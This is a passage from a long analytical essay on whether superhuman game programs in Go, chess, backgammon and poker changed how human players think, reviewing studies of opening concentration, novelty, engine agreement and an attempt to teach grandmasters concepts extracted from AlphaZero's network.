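The essayist Henrik Karlsson doubts that access to the machine's reasoning explains the change. He suggests that open programs allowed "massive input learning", in which players absorb patterns directly from a flood of examples. AlphaGo had left only a little over a hundred public games, whereas Leela Zero could generate as many as a player wanted, from any position. Karlsson even wonders whether reasoning had been holding people back, because human rules of thumb are simplifications that a program doesn't need. From reading online forums, he also has the impression that people mostly use Lizzie to find the moves where their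 chance of winning suddenly dropped. Feedback on players' own mistakes, which AlphaGo's game records couldn't provide, is therefore a third possible explanation.

A strong amateur replied to Karlsson that forum users are mostly casual players, and that stronger ones question the program. For example, the program recommends a move that seems to have an obvious refutation, but the expected continuation doesn't include it. The player enters the refutation, sees that it fails because of one particular stone, and knows what to look for next time. The player couldn't learn this from the recommended move alone, because a slight change in the surrounding stones can change which move is best.

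A surprising Go move could be due to almost anything on the board. A player can rule out possibilities by changing one thing at a time, much as feature attributions ruled them out for Bauer's investors. But the amateur also points out that a player who explores hundreds of lines gets a lot of concentrated practice at recognising patterns, so both accounts could be true. Separating them would require a group of players with unlimited AI games but no evaluations or expected continuations, which none of these studies had.

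Shin and colleagues credit the "reasoning processes" of AI, while Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) state in *The dual edges of AI* that AI does not explain. The same distinction reconciles these claims. Shin's team uses "reasoning" to mean candidate moves, win probabilities and continuations, which the tools provide, while Choi's team uses "explaining" to mean telling a player why one pattern is better than another. The tools don't give that reason, so the player has to work it out. The player's idea may be useful even if the network doesn't use it.

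### What the gap measures

Leela Zero both chooses the comparison move and scores it, so a smaller gap means a player agrees more with the program's valuation, which is not quite the same as playing better. Shin and colleagues' 2020 version shows that the measure picks up agreement well. A professional who later admitted to using AI during an online match had an average gap of 1.02 points in that match, against 2.35 in her other games.

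Their evidence that a smaller gap also means better play is less convincing. They report that winners had smaller gaps than losers, averaging 3.43 points against 3.88, but arithmetic nearly guarantees this. A game starts roughly even and ends with the winner's chance near 100%, so the loser must have given away about 50 points more in total. The result shows that the program can identify who is winning late in the game, but it is little evidence that the program is right about the twentieth move.

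A later study, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used KataGo, a stronger successor to Leela Zero, to score 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. Decision quality was nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016–2017. The measured improvement therefore doesn't depend only on Leela Zero's evaluations, although both programs learned by playing against themselves and may share some errors. Tournament results can't show whether players improved overall, because win rates stay the same if everybody improves together.

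Since these programs are far stronger than any human, professionals who agree with them in the opening probably play better on the whole. But professionals may also have adopted the programs' mistakes, which researchers could test using known blind spots. KataGo used to misread certain nested groups of stones so badly that people could exploit it, until its developers trained it on examples. None of these studies checks whether professionals who trained with AI misjudge similar positions.

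The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz, in *Go Lives*, that the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, sometimes says in commentaries that a KataGo recommendation is an error and names another move as correct. That suggests Shin has learned from the program without accepting all its evaluations, though one exceptional player may not be typical.

### From 200 patterns to 20

Choi and colleagues (2025) studied joseki directly. From almost 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021, they extracted the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fought, then calculated how often professionals used each pattern each year.

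For about fifteen years, the four commonest patterns together made up 8–13% of play. After the release of Leela, their share rose to 37%. The team also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration that economists usually apply to markets. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + ...

If players used *N* patterns equally often, each share would be 1/*N*, and the index would be

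HHI = *N* × (1/*N*)² = 1/*N*.

The concentration index rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05, equivalent to a drop from about 200 equally used patterns (1/0.005) to about 20 (1/0.05).

Professionals played one very popular pattern and many less common ones, so the change in the index doesn't mean that they gave up 180 patterns. The popular pattern, which almost nobody had played before the programs, rose to 18.7% of play. Its squared share is about 0.035, so at its peak it could account for most of the new index.

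Four of the five most common patterns of the AI era had been rare before it, and the old favourites quickly fell out of use. Among the depths of change, this is good evidence that a category boundary moved. Professionals still have a category of fair exchanges in the corner, but it now excludes sequences that earlier generations considered fair and includes others that they hardly played. Some older knowledge is also becoming less useful. Morse mentions the Large Avalanche, a joseki with so many traps that a player once had to know all of it before trying it against a professional.

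The strongest players converged most. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because AI doesn't explain its moves, it takes great skill to work out why they are good and how to continue after them, and that the best players had nobody else to learn from. Both reasons are plausible, but the top players may also study more. Age could account for part of the difference between ranks too, since players under 28 improved more than older ones in the team's 2021 paper.

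Great skill did not stop Go professionals from abandoning patterns they had studied since childhood. Bauer's property experts, by contrast, gave little weight to explanations that contradicted their confident beliefs. A likely reason is that the property experts had no evidence that their AI was any good, while the Go players had watched theirs beat the best professionals.

### More novelty and less variety

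The 2023 study by Shin and colleagues seems to point the other way, because it finds that professionals became more inventive. The team went through the first 60 moves of each game and found the first move that produced a sequence not present in any earlier game. The earlier this move comes, the higher the game's novelty score:

novelty = 60 − number of the first new move

Novelty rose sharply after the programs arrived, and the new moves got better. A game's first new move was on average about 0.61 points worse than other moves before AI and about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

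These findings are compatible because Shin's team compares each game with earlier ones, while Choi's team compares games from the same year with each other. If all professionals drop the old openings and take up the same few new ones, their games will differ from earlier games but closely resemble each other.

The teams also compare different amounts of the board. Choi's patterns cover one corner, while Shin's team counts a sequence as old only if all the stones so far match an earlier game. Twenty patterns in each of four corners give 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations, before counting the orders in which players could build them. Players can therefore reuse a small set of corner patterns and still produce a new game almost every time.

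Morse describes a change in style that could produce this result. Players used to complete a joseki once they had begun it. According to Morse, players learned from the programs that there is always some board position in which they should stop early and play elsewhere. Mixing unfinished joseki in different orders would lead to new whole-board positions very early in a game.

Choi's measure may miss some of this variety because the team excluded corners where the players did not alternate. This happens when one player goes elsewhere and the other then plays twice in the same corner. If players now break off patterns more often, the joseki they still complete could have become more uniform while their openings as a whole did not. The rise in concentration is so large that it is unlikely to be an artefact, but it describes only completed corner patterns, not the whole opening.

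### Memorised sequences or new concepts?

A player could improve by all these measures just by memorising what the AI plays. Shin and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The remaining moves still improved. (Karlsson takes these percentages as shares of the improvement, but they are shares of the moves.)
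- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a new whole-board sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 improved as well.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the AI's preferred line. These improved too.
- They looked at new moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and found that they too were coming earlier in the game.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AIs to the historical record, so that sequences copied from such games would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

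The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale objects in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how people memorise Go. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but Go players memorise corners separately. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, yet up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised in their local setting. The opening also offers many moves that are almost equally good, and players know several of them, so a reply to the AI's third choice can come from memory too.

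This is a strong objection. It weakens the tests that rely on whole-board novelty, and partly explains how moves that differ from the AI's first choice could improve without any understanding. It also fits another finding from Choi and colleagues (2025), that professionals now spend less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages of the game. People recalling an answer should play faster, though people who understand a position well might too.

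The critic also argues that if players had understood the AI's ideas, they should play better even after the memorised part of the game, but sees no progress after move 60. Exactly where improvement stops is uncertain. The 2021 study by Shin and colleagues counts each player's moves separately, so its 50 moves cover about the first 100 stones, by which time local patterns have begun to affect each other. The 2023 study examined only the first 60 moves of the game and reports improvement up to move 50.

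Players may also have improved somewhat in the middle of the game even if the gap there stayed flat. White receives compensation points for moving second, and on the critic's computer, raising them from 6.5 to 7.5 on an empty board raises White's chance of winning from 44% to 60%. One point can therefore change the chance of winning by 16 percentage points when a game is close, but it changes almost nothing when one side is far ahead. If better openings now keep games close for longer, an equally large mistake on move 120 will reduce a player's chance of winning more than it used to. Players might then need to improve just to keep the gap where it was. This is only a possibility, but researchers could check it by scoring old and new games in points on the board instead of chances of winning.

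Lessons from AI are also hard to apply in the middle game. Shin and colleagues (2021) suggest that positions there are too complex and varied for players to learn much from studying them. A player might understand an AI idea about corners but have no use for it in a fight across the centre. The lack of visible improvement in the middle game is therefore evidence against a general change in how professionals think about Go, but not against new concepts that apply mainly to openings.

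### What players say they learned

Players describe both copying and understanding. In *Article*, forum user towforce (2026) quotes *MIT Technology Review* interviews in which Lee Sedol compares playing AI moves to copying from "an answer key". A leading professional says in the same article that the AI seems to be "thinking in a higher dimension". People can evidently use moves without understanding their purpose, and when they do, their repertoire has changed more than their concepts.

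Shin Jinseo's practice is more like the interactive exploration that Karlsson's correspondent described. According to Live in the Future, he works through KataGo's suggestions every morning and rearranges the stones to understand them. In data from the Korean league, 37.5% of his moves matched the AI's choice, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals. Even his moves usually differ from the AI's, though many of the differing moves will be nearly equal in value.

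In 2026 Shin Jinseo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two of them. According to Morse, KataGo started one of the most complicated joseki in Go in the second game, and Shin played it perfectly because he had memorised the answers from KataGo itself. In the third game, he deliberately gave up small amounts of his lead to keep the position simple. He chose that strategy for this opponent and could hardly have copied it from KataGo's ordinary recommendations. However, KataGo was running without some of the settings that make it more aggressive in handicap games, so the result doesn't show how much closer humans have come to its strength.

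Weaker players seem especially likely to mistake agreement for understanding. *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* (2026), by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, the Go teacher who wrote the tuesdaybornwhale critique, describes this. She estimates that about half the students at an online Go school had secretly used AI in at least one practice game. Those who confessed said they had stayed in control and used the program to express their own ideas. People who checked a suspicious game with AI also tended to conclude that the AI's move had been the "natural" one all along. This could be a small shift in what looks right to them, but it may disappear when they stop consulting the AI. Recognising a good move after seeing it is much easier than finding it alone, so a person's judgement of moves they are shown may come to agree with the program's long before their own play does.

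The best evidence for a new concept is Morse's claim about unfinished joseki. He says strong players used to learn long sequences, and now rely more on principles to decide which parts of a sequence suit the rest of the board. This would be a deeper change than swapping one set of patterns for another, because it would alter what a joseki is and how it relates to the whole board. Morse uses the programs in a way that could teach such principles. He predicts that a certain move will gain half a point, finds that KataGo's estimate is a three-point loss, and revises his theory. But he also says he doesn't know very well how the top professionals work with AI. We also can't tell from the game records whether a player broke off a sequence because of a principle or because KataGo had once done so in a similar position.

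## Have engines changed how chess, backgammon and poker players think?

Chess players had superhuman programs about a decade before Go players did. By the mid-2000s, chess engines (programs that play and analyse the game) were stronger than any human, even on an ordinary PC. The neural engines that appeared from 2017 therefore brought a different way of judging positions more than a new level of strength. In Go, superhuman strength and a new way of judging positions arrived together, so chess can help separate their effects on players.

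### Two kinds of judgement

An engine needs a way of looking ahead and a way of scoring the positions it reaches. In older engines such as Stockfish 8, people wrote the scoring formula by hand. It was a weighted sum:

score = *a* × material + *b* × mobility + *c* × king safety + ...

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019) reproduces such a sum for one middlegame position. White's scores under ten headings, including −52 for material, +79 for the king and +26 for the placement of the pieces, add up to −8, which is almost level. A human coach would recognise nearly every heading. Schut and colleagues point out that early engines relied on human knowledge and were strong because they could calculate a huge number of variations. A player could learn from such an engine that an attack fails on the seventh move, or that a cue deserves more weight, but its formula contained few categories that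 players didn't already have.

AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing 44 million games against itself. It gives each position an expected score, such as 65.7%, without breaking it down into categories. Matthew Lai, an engineer on the project, told Sadler and Regan that older engines had to give features such as mobility low weights, because their formulas applied those weights in almost every position, even where the features didn't matter. A neural network can give mobility a high weight in one position and ignore it in another.

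Stockfish scores a position by the single best line it finds, whereas AlphaZero averages over all the lines it examines, giving more weight to those it examines most. An average favours positions where many continuations are good, even if none wins yet. Players who studied AlphaZero's games could therefore learn new judgements about which positions are promising, as well as new tactics, but like Go players, they had to work out the reasons themselves. Stockfish, whose scores were easier to explain, had less to add to human concepts.

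Neural engines don't all prefer the same chess moves either. In *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, Doggers compares four versions of AlphaZero, each trained from scratch, in a famous opening, the Ruy Lopez. Two versions gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply 86–89%. A player who adopts one network's preference may be adopting one that arose by chance in training.

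### The march of the rook's pawn

The rook's pawn starts at the edge of the board, in front of a rook. Chess teachers have traditionally warned against pushing the pawns near one's own king without good reason, and against attacking on the side of the board before the centre is secure. Players pushed the rook's pawn mostly as part of a direct attack.

AlphaZero often pushed its h-pawn, and not only to make immediate threats. If White's pawn reaches h6, near Black's castled king, it takes away one of the king's escape squares, and Black may have to guard against checkmate for the rest of the game. An older engine that found no gain within its search would assign little value to this. A network that learns from the results of whole games can learn to associate such a pawn with a win forty moves later.

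Sadler and Regan made "the march of the rook's pawn" one of the seven themes of their book. They write that AlphaZero frequently advances the pawn during an attack and "plants it close to the opponent's king". Sadler, a grandmaster, found the pattern in AlphaZero's games and put it into words, so readers of the book learned a human concept fitted to the machine's behaviour. Nobody knows whether the network contains anything that corresponds to it.

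The plan was older than AlphaZero. Sadler and Regan include a 2007 game in which Magnus Carlsen, later world champion, pushed his rook's pawn twice against Vasily Ivanchuk's Grünfeld Defence. The advanced pawn helped Carlsen force a weakness near Ivanchuk's king, and he then switched his queen to the other side of the board and won a piece. Doknjas (2022), in *How the AI Revolution Impacted Chess (1/2)*, agrees that the idea was not new and says that neural engines rate it far higher than older engines did. He also reports that a line using it against the Grünfeld became sharply more popular from 2019, as top players took up neural engines.

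The timing is consistent with AI influencing chess players, but it can't show which source they learned from. DeepMind published ten AlphaZero games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later. Leela Chess Zero, a free engine built on the same methods, appeared in 2018, and Sadler and Regan's book followed in January 2019. Players therefore got the moves, an interactive tool and a human explanation within about a year. Top players also copy one another, and chess had no comparison group without access to AI, as Go had with players in the Korean military. González-Díaz and Palacios-Huerta addressed the spread of AlphaZero's ideas in a 2022 working paper, *AlphaZero Ideas*, but in 2025 Schut and colleagues still called it a preliminary question whether players had adopted them.

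This looks like a shift in cue weights, and the case doesn't show players forming a new category. They already knew the plan and came to value it more highly, and probably in more positions. That may have moved the boundary of what they count as a sound pawn advance.

### Do players' moves now match the engines'?

The best-known testimony comes from Carlsen, who in June 2019 called AlphaZero a "hero" and claimed to have become "a very different player in terms of style". *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) opens with this remark. Between July 2018 and October 2020, Carlsen played 125 top-level games without a loss, often giving up material for long-term advantages.

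Bilalić and colleagues also compared 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021 with the choices of Stockfish 16. The moves came from games played by each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65, and included their opponents' moves. For the overall top 20, the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice correlated with the strength of the best available engine (0.70). This is weak evidence of influence, because any two things that mostly rise over the same period will be correlated. The share also grew by only about 2% between 1995 and 2010.

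Young players improved suddenly around 1999, when PCs, strong engines and online game collections were becoming widely available, but established players showed no such jump. This difference is plausible because young players were still forming their habits and had more to learn. However, the study can't separate the effect of engines from that of the internet.

Bilalić and colleagues found no jump in the quality of top chess players' moves after neural engines arrived. Quality even fell in 2020 and 2021, which may reflect faster games and tournaments played from home during the pandemic. Carlsen's moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best by the engine's standard, but not quite as good as in the early 2010s. In Go, by contrast, professionals' openings became much more like AI's once they could use the new programs.

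Bilalić and colleagues suggest that chess players had less left to learn. Before neural engines, chess programs were already rated about 200 points above the best humans, while the strongest Go program was far weaker than professionals. If this is right, much of the change in Go came from players gaining access to a superhuman program for the first time, and a new way of judging positions has less effect on its own.

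But the study may have missed the change that Carlsen described. It leaves out the first ten moves of every game, so it can't detect many changes in openings. A player can also change style by choosing differently among moves that the engine scores as nearly equal, which hardly affects measured accuracy. So Carlsen may have changed style, but the evidence is his own account and commentators' impressions.

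*AI-powered mechanisms as judges*, a 2024 proposal for breaking ties in chess, argues that top players now play more like engines. It cites nine tied world championship matches, in which the total value that players lost through inferior moves appears to have fallen over time. But these totals cover whole matches, and the 2018 match had 12 classical games while several older ones had 24, so the totals would have fallen somewhat even if players had not improved.

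Earlier chess computers had a clearer effect on ordinary players. Bilalić and colleagues describe research by Gaessler and Piezunka which found that West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who mostly couldn't. The computers helped only players weaker than the machine. *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* (2023) adds that people who trained with the computers did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make any. This resembles a human concept falling out of use, except that these players may never have acquired it.

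### Have openings narrowed?

According to TechSpot, masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines they have checked with engines. If everyone checks the same lines with the same engine, everyone might end up playing the same openings. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that many professionals have warned of such homogenisation. Its survey of expert student and faculty players, from 18 universities in 10 countries, supports the worry. However, the survey records what players believe, and players can notice a few fashionable lines but miss variety elsewhere. Frisoni and colleagues also say that the styles of today's elite players largely overlap, but they don't compare them with players from before engines.

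The game records are more mixed. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) analysed almost 3.45 million master-level games from 1971 to 2019. The shares of the different first moves stayed mostly constant, but choices a few moves later changed more. In one position of the Najdorf Sicilian, a popular defence, three replies remained common throughout, one almost disappeared and another spread rapidly, so the repertoire changed without an obvious loss of variety. Lappo and colleagues think engines may have contributed, but they didn't test this, and their data include only about two years of neural engines. They also didn't calculate an overall index of concentration like the one Choi's team used for Go.

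Chess players also have a reason not to converge completely. A player who always chooses the engine's first move is easy to prepare for, because the opponent can memorise the best answers. A slightly worse move that the opponent hasn't studied may be more likely to win. For certain moves, Lappo and colleagues found signs that players favour rare choices over common ones. Engines may therefore make players' judgements more alike without making their games equally alike, since players who agree on which moves are sound can still choose different ones to surprise each other.

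### Backgammon and the five-point

Backgammon players had a similar experience a quarter of a century before AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its best-known departure from expert play was on opening rolls of 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. Experts usually played the 1 by "slotting", putting a single piece on their own five-point, a valuable position. If the opponent missed that piece, the player could secure the point on the next turn, but if the opponent hit it, the player lost a lot of ground. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two pieces at the far end of the board.

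In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Tesauro reported that experts had come to agree with the program's choice after further analysis. Backgammon players can check whether such a choice is better by playing the position out thousands of times after each candidate move, with new dice rolls, and comparing the results. This check is not fully independent if a program makes the later moves, because its mistakes could favour one of the candidates.

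A play that experts had considered correct now counted as a mistake, so a category boundary moved. This was probably because they gave more weight to the risk of being hit, though they still thought the five-point was valuable. They didn't need a new concept to understand the correction. The evidence is the program creator's account of expert opinion, which is weaker than a count of opening plays before and after the program appeared.

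### Poker and the range

Poker players' thinking may have undergone a deeper change. A poker solver is a program that calculates a strategy for both players such that neither could gain much by changing theirs. It works with ranges, which are all the hands each player could have at that point, rather than with the opponent's actual hand. It also works with frequencies, such as betting a certain hand 70% of the time and checking it otherwise.

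A simple case shows why frequencies matter. Suppose that there are 100 chips in the pot and one round of betting is left. Alice bets 100 chips, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff that is sure to lose if Bob calls. Bob risks 100 chips to win 200. If a share *q* of Alice's bets are bluffs, his average gain from calling is

200*q* − 100(1 − *q*) = 300*q* − 100.

This is zero when *q* = 1/3. If Alice bluffs more than a third of the time, Bob should always call, and if she bluffs less, he should always fold. Bob's own frequency follows in the same way. If he calls with a share *c* of his hands, Alice's average gain from a bluff is

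100(1 − *c*) − 100*c* = 100 − 200*c*.

This is zero when *c* = 1/2, so Bob should call with about half of the hands that he could have here.

Without these concepts, Bob decides whether to call by asking whether Alice is bluffing this time. If he thinks in ranges, he instead asks whether his hand is in the better half of those he could hold. He may then fold a hand that looks strong or call with one that looks weak, and can regard a losing call as correct. This would be a new category in the full sense, because he would be evaluating a whole strategy rather than a single hand.

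The form of a solver's output probably helped players take up its concepts. A chess player can explain an engine's move in any terms, but a solver's answer is a chart of hands and percentages, which makes no sense to someone who doesn't think in ranges. People developed these concepts, though, and built them into the software. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed how often to bluff in a simplified version of poker, and poker writers discussed ranges before solvers became popular. Solvers gave players exact numbers for real situations and a strong reason to learn the vocabulary. The evidence that solvers changed how players think is also mostly testimony, and a player can talk about ranges without using them at the table.

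### Checking with the engine, explaining without it

One reply is that players keep their human explanations and use the engine only to check them, and there are good reasons to believe it. Sadler and Regan describe AlphaZero's play under headings such as outposts and piece activity, which chess players had used for generations, and they say that much of its play matches accepted human wisdom. A blog post on Lichess, a free chess site, argues that people often know the concept behind an AlphaZero move but miss a critical detail in the variations. In its example, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance. Strong players already have the concept of provoking weaknesses, but they must also calculate that a later line is good for White, instead of clearly bad, with the pawn one square further forward.

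The reply explains why the shift in chess seems shallower than the one in poker. But checking moves with an engine can also change concepts. If the engine repeatedly gives low ratings to moves that a player justified by one principle and high ratings to moves justified by another, the player will probably trust the first principle less. Players can keep stating a principle in the same words while giving it a different weight in their decisions. Backgammon players, for example, went on saying that the five-point was valuable after they had stopped slotting it.

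The reply also depends on players having learned human explanations before they started using engines. This is true of Carlsen's generation and earlier ones, but perhaps less so of players who have trained with engines since childhood. Fraser, in *The Grandmasters Who Never Read a Chess Book*, quotes an article which claims that long-term strategy has become secondary for young players "because computers have taught them to play in a different way". This evidence is second-hand, and Fraser's own example complicates it, because the trainer of Javokhir Sindarov, one of these young grandmasters, has students work at a board for eight hours a day without a computer.

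## Can people learn concepts first found inside a model?

Players who study with an engine see its moves and have to guess the ideas behind them. Researchers can also look for a concept in a network's activations and then teach it to people. If that works, people could learn concepts that only machines have had, without first spotting a pattern in hundreds of games, as Sadler and Regan had to with the rook's pawn.

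Schut and colleagues made the most direct attempt to teach people concepts found inside a model, using AlphaZero's chess network and four grandmasters. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already searched the network for concepts that people could label. Schut's team wanted concepts without labels, so it needed a method that didn't require knowing in advance what to look for.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

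Schut and colleagues first looked for positions that AlphaZero had learned to handle late in its training. They compared the finished program with an earlier version rated 75 points lower. In 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself, they found 3,974 positions where the two versions chose different moves. The finished program had presumably learned something about these positions that the earlier version had not.

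AlphaZero examines many possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers took the line it preferred and a line it had rated clearly lower, and assumed that some concept accounts for the preference. If this concept is a direction in the network's activations, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line. They therefore looked for the vector *v* that solves this problem:

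minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + ... + |*v*ₙ|

subject to *v · z*⁺ ≥ *v · z*⁻ at every step of the two lines.

Here *z*⁺ is the list of activations after a given number of moves along the preferred line, and *z*⁻ is the list after the same number of moves along the rejected one. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line at each step. The objective favours a vector that puts weight on only a few activations. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 activations, so a huge number of vectors could meet the constraints, and the objective selects a simple one. If one activation is clearly higher all along the preferred line while the others go up and down, the solution may put all its weight on that one. (Taken literally, a vector of zeros would also satisfy the constraint, so the software presumably required some minimum difference.)

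This is a convex optimisation problem, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. The team narrowed the possibilities further by adding rejected lines that branch off later. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the team reversed the inequality.

The researchers checked the method on concepts that already had human labels. The resulting vectors fitted 99% of unseen examples when the concept was whether a particular piece was present, 92% for strategic themes such as open files, and only 76% for the terms in Stockfish's scoring formula. Pushing the network's activations along the better vectors for strategic themes made AlphaZero solve more puzzles on those themes, so the network was using these vectors.

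### Which concepts are teachable and new?

Most of the vectors were no use for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others represented concepts that players already knew. The team removed them with two filters.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The "student" was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. The researchers trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others. They also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from getting better at chess in general. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts whose results Schut and colleagues show, the student made 50 passes through a small set of examples and reached a level that AlphaZero had taken 10,000 to 250,000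 training steps to reach by itself.

The second filter tested for novelty. The team fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games into the network and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. It then tried to rebuild each concept vector from each set of directions:

novelty = error using directions from human games − error using directions from AlphaZero's games

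A concept passed if this number was positive no matter how many directions the researchers used. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters.

A vector that passes the novelty filter is a good candidate for a concept that only the machine has, but the filter can't establish that no human has it. The filter compares two sets of games as AlphaZero's network represents them. Because the network learned from AlphaZero's games, it may represent positions from those games in more detail even if they contain no new concepts. Grandmasters may also know ideas that seldom appear in their games because opponents avoid them. Schut and colleagues concede that a complex new concept may be closely related to more general ones that players already know.

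### Teaching four grandmasters

The team then picked example positions for each concept, which it called prototypes, where the same vector separated AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. For the human study, the team dropped positions with answers in endgame databases and positions where AlphaZero's evaluation was unstable.

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though the results don't identify who got which score. Each studied three or four concepts, with different concepts for different players. They worked at home, in three phases:

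- In Phase 1, they spent two hours solving four puzzles per concept.
- In Phase 2, they spent an hour studying the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines and some alternatives. They got no explanation in words.
- In Phase 3, they spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts, without AlphaZero's help.

The number of puzzles each player solved was as follows:

| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
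|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The journal version gives the last score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%. The team says each player saw 36 to 48 puzzles, but that total counts the Phase 1 puzzles again in Phase 2, so each player saw only about 24 to 32 different puzzles.

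All four players improved. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in sixteen. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, those rises and falls imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

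### A concept that one grandmaster learned

One grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four on a concept that combines improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In the first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, as in the Lichess example. The advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so in one continuation White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

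In the second puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to push a pawn on the side where White was already attacking. AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn advance on the other side, directly in front of its own king. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

In Phase 3, the same player found AlphaZero's move in two new positions. In the first, White's bishop move would force a black rook to a passive square before White began play on the other side of the board. In the second, Black's bishop move discouraged White from advancing a pawn and made Black's pieces more active.

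These moves are similar in spirit, but Schut and colleagues admit that it is hard to say exactly what unites them. They tried to describe the concept by finding which human-labelled concepts tend to occur with it, and found links to "space" and "recapture". However, their method linked 29% of all pairs of concepts, so a link is weak evidence of what a concept means.

The improvement might also be luck. A player who solves a third of such puzzles on average would go from solving none of four to at least two of four by chance about 8% of the time, so one such jump among the study's 13 concepts would be unsurprising.

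### A concept that another attempt failed to teach

Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. In Phase 1, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance on the king's side, but missed a later queen move that supported it. In Phase 3, AlphaZero again did not try to win back its missing pawn and instead advanced a pawn on the far left of the board. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could protect the extra material with a rook. AlphaZero kept pushing the pawn because defending the material would leave the rook badly placed.

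Schut and colleagues conclude that the player didn't learn this concept, and suggest the reason is that people give more priority to king safety and less to space and active pieces. One answer before and one after are weak evidence of either failure or success. But the explanation fits a broader pattern in the study, in which grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their Phase 3 comments and then chose a different one. They apparently saw the idea but didn't trust it enough to play it, much as a loan officer might predict that a credit model will refuse an application without agreeing with the refusal.

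### Did they learn concepts or a type of puzzle?

In Phase 3, the grandmasters worked without AlphaZero on positions they hadn't seen, so they were doing more than relying on its output. But Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters, although they had compared student networks trained on a concept with ones trained on random positions.

The grandmasters might have learned what kind of puzzle they were solving. After an hour of seeing that the answers were often quiet, counterintuitive moves, a strong player would look harder for such moves. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas. That is only partly convincing, since one of these players initially solved none of 12 puzzles. A comparison group that spent Phase 2 on other late-learned AlphaZero positions, unrelated to the tested concepts, would have shown whether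 the concept vectors contributed anything. Without one, we can't rule out that the players improved simply from studying very good chess.

The researchers assigned puzzles to Phase 1 or Phase 3 at random, so they didn't deliberately make one set harder. But each phase had only four puzzles per concept, so one set could easily have been harder by chance. The study also had no later test, so it can't show whether the players kept what they learned.

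Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero causes further problems. The researchers marked an answer wrong if the move differed from AlphaZero's, or if it matched but the player's comments contained incorrect reasoning. The second rule sensibly guards against lucky guesses. But the researchers didn't remove puzzles where several moves were about equally good. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero moved a rook, while the grandmaster preferred other moves that the researchers accept were also viable.

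In another position, AlphaZero played a pawn move that led straight to a draw. A grandmaster called it "practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. AlphaZero learned by playing an equally strong opponent, so its training did not reward distinguishing an easy draw from a difficult one. Human players have a concept of setting an opponent practical problems, which AlphaZero seems to lack. A player who learned to choose AlphaZero's move here would score better in the study, even though they would win fewer tournament games.

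The study therefore shows that four grandmasters agreed with AlphaZero more often after studying its lines for an hour. Most likely, they changed how they weighted cues, giving less weight to material and king safety and more to space and activity. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it applies to a position. The grandmasters may have learned a wholly new category, but the study didn't test for one. They never saw which puzzles belonged to the same concept, and nobody asked them to sort new positions into examples and non-examples.

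### New cues for an old category

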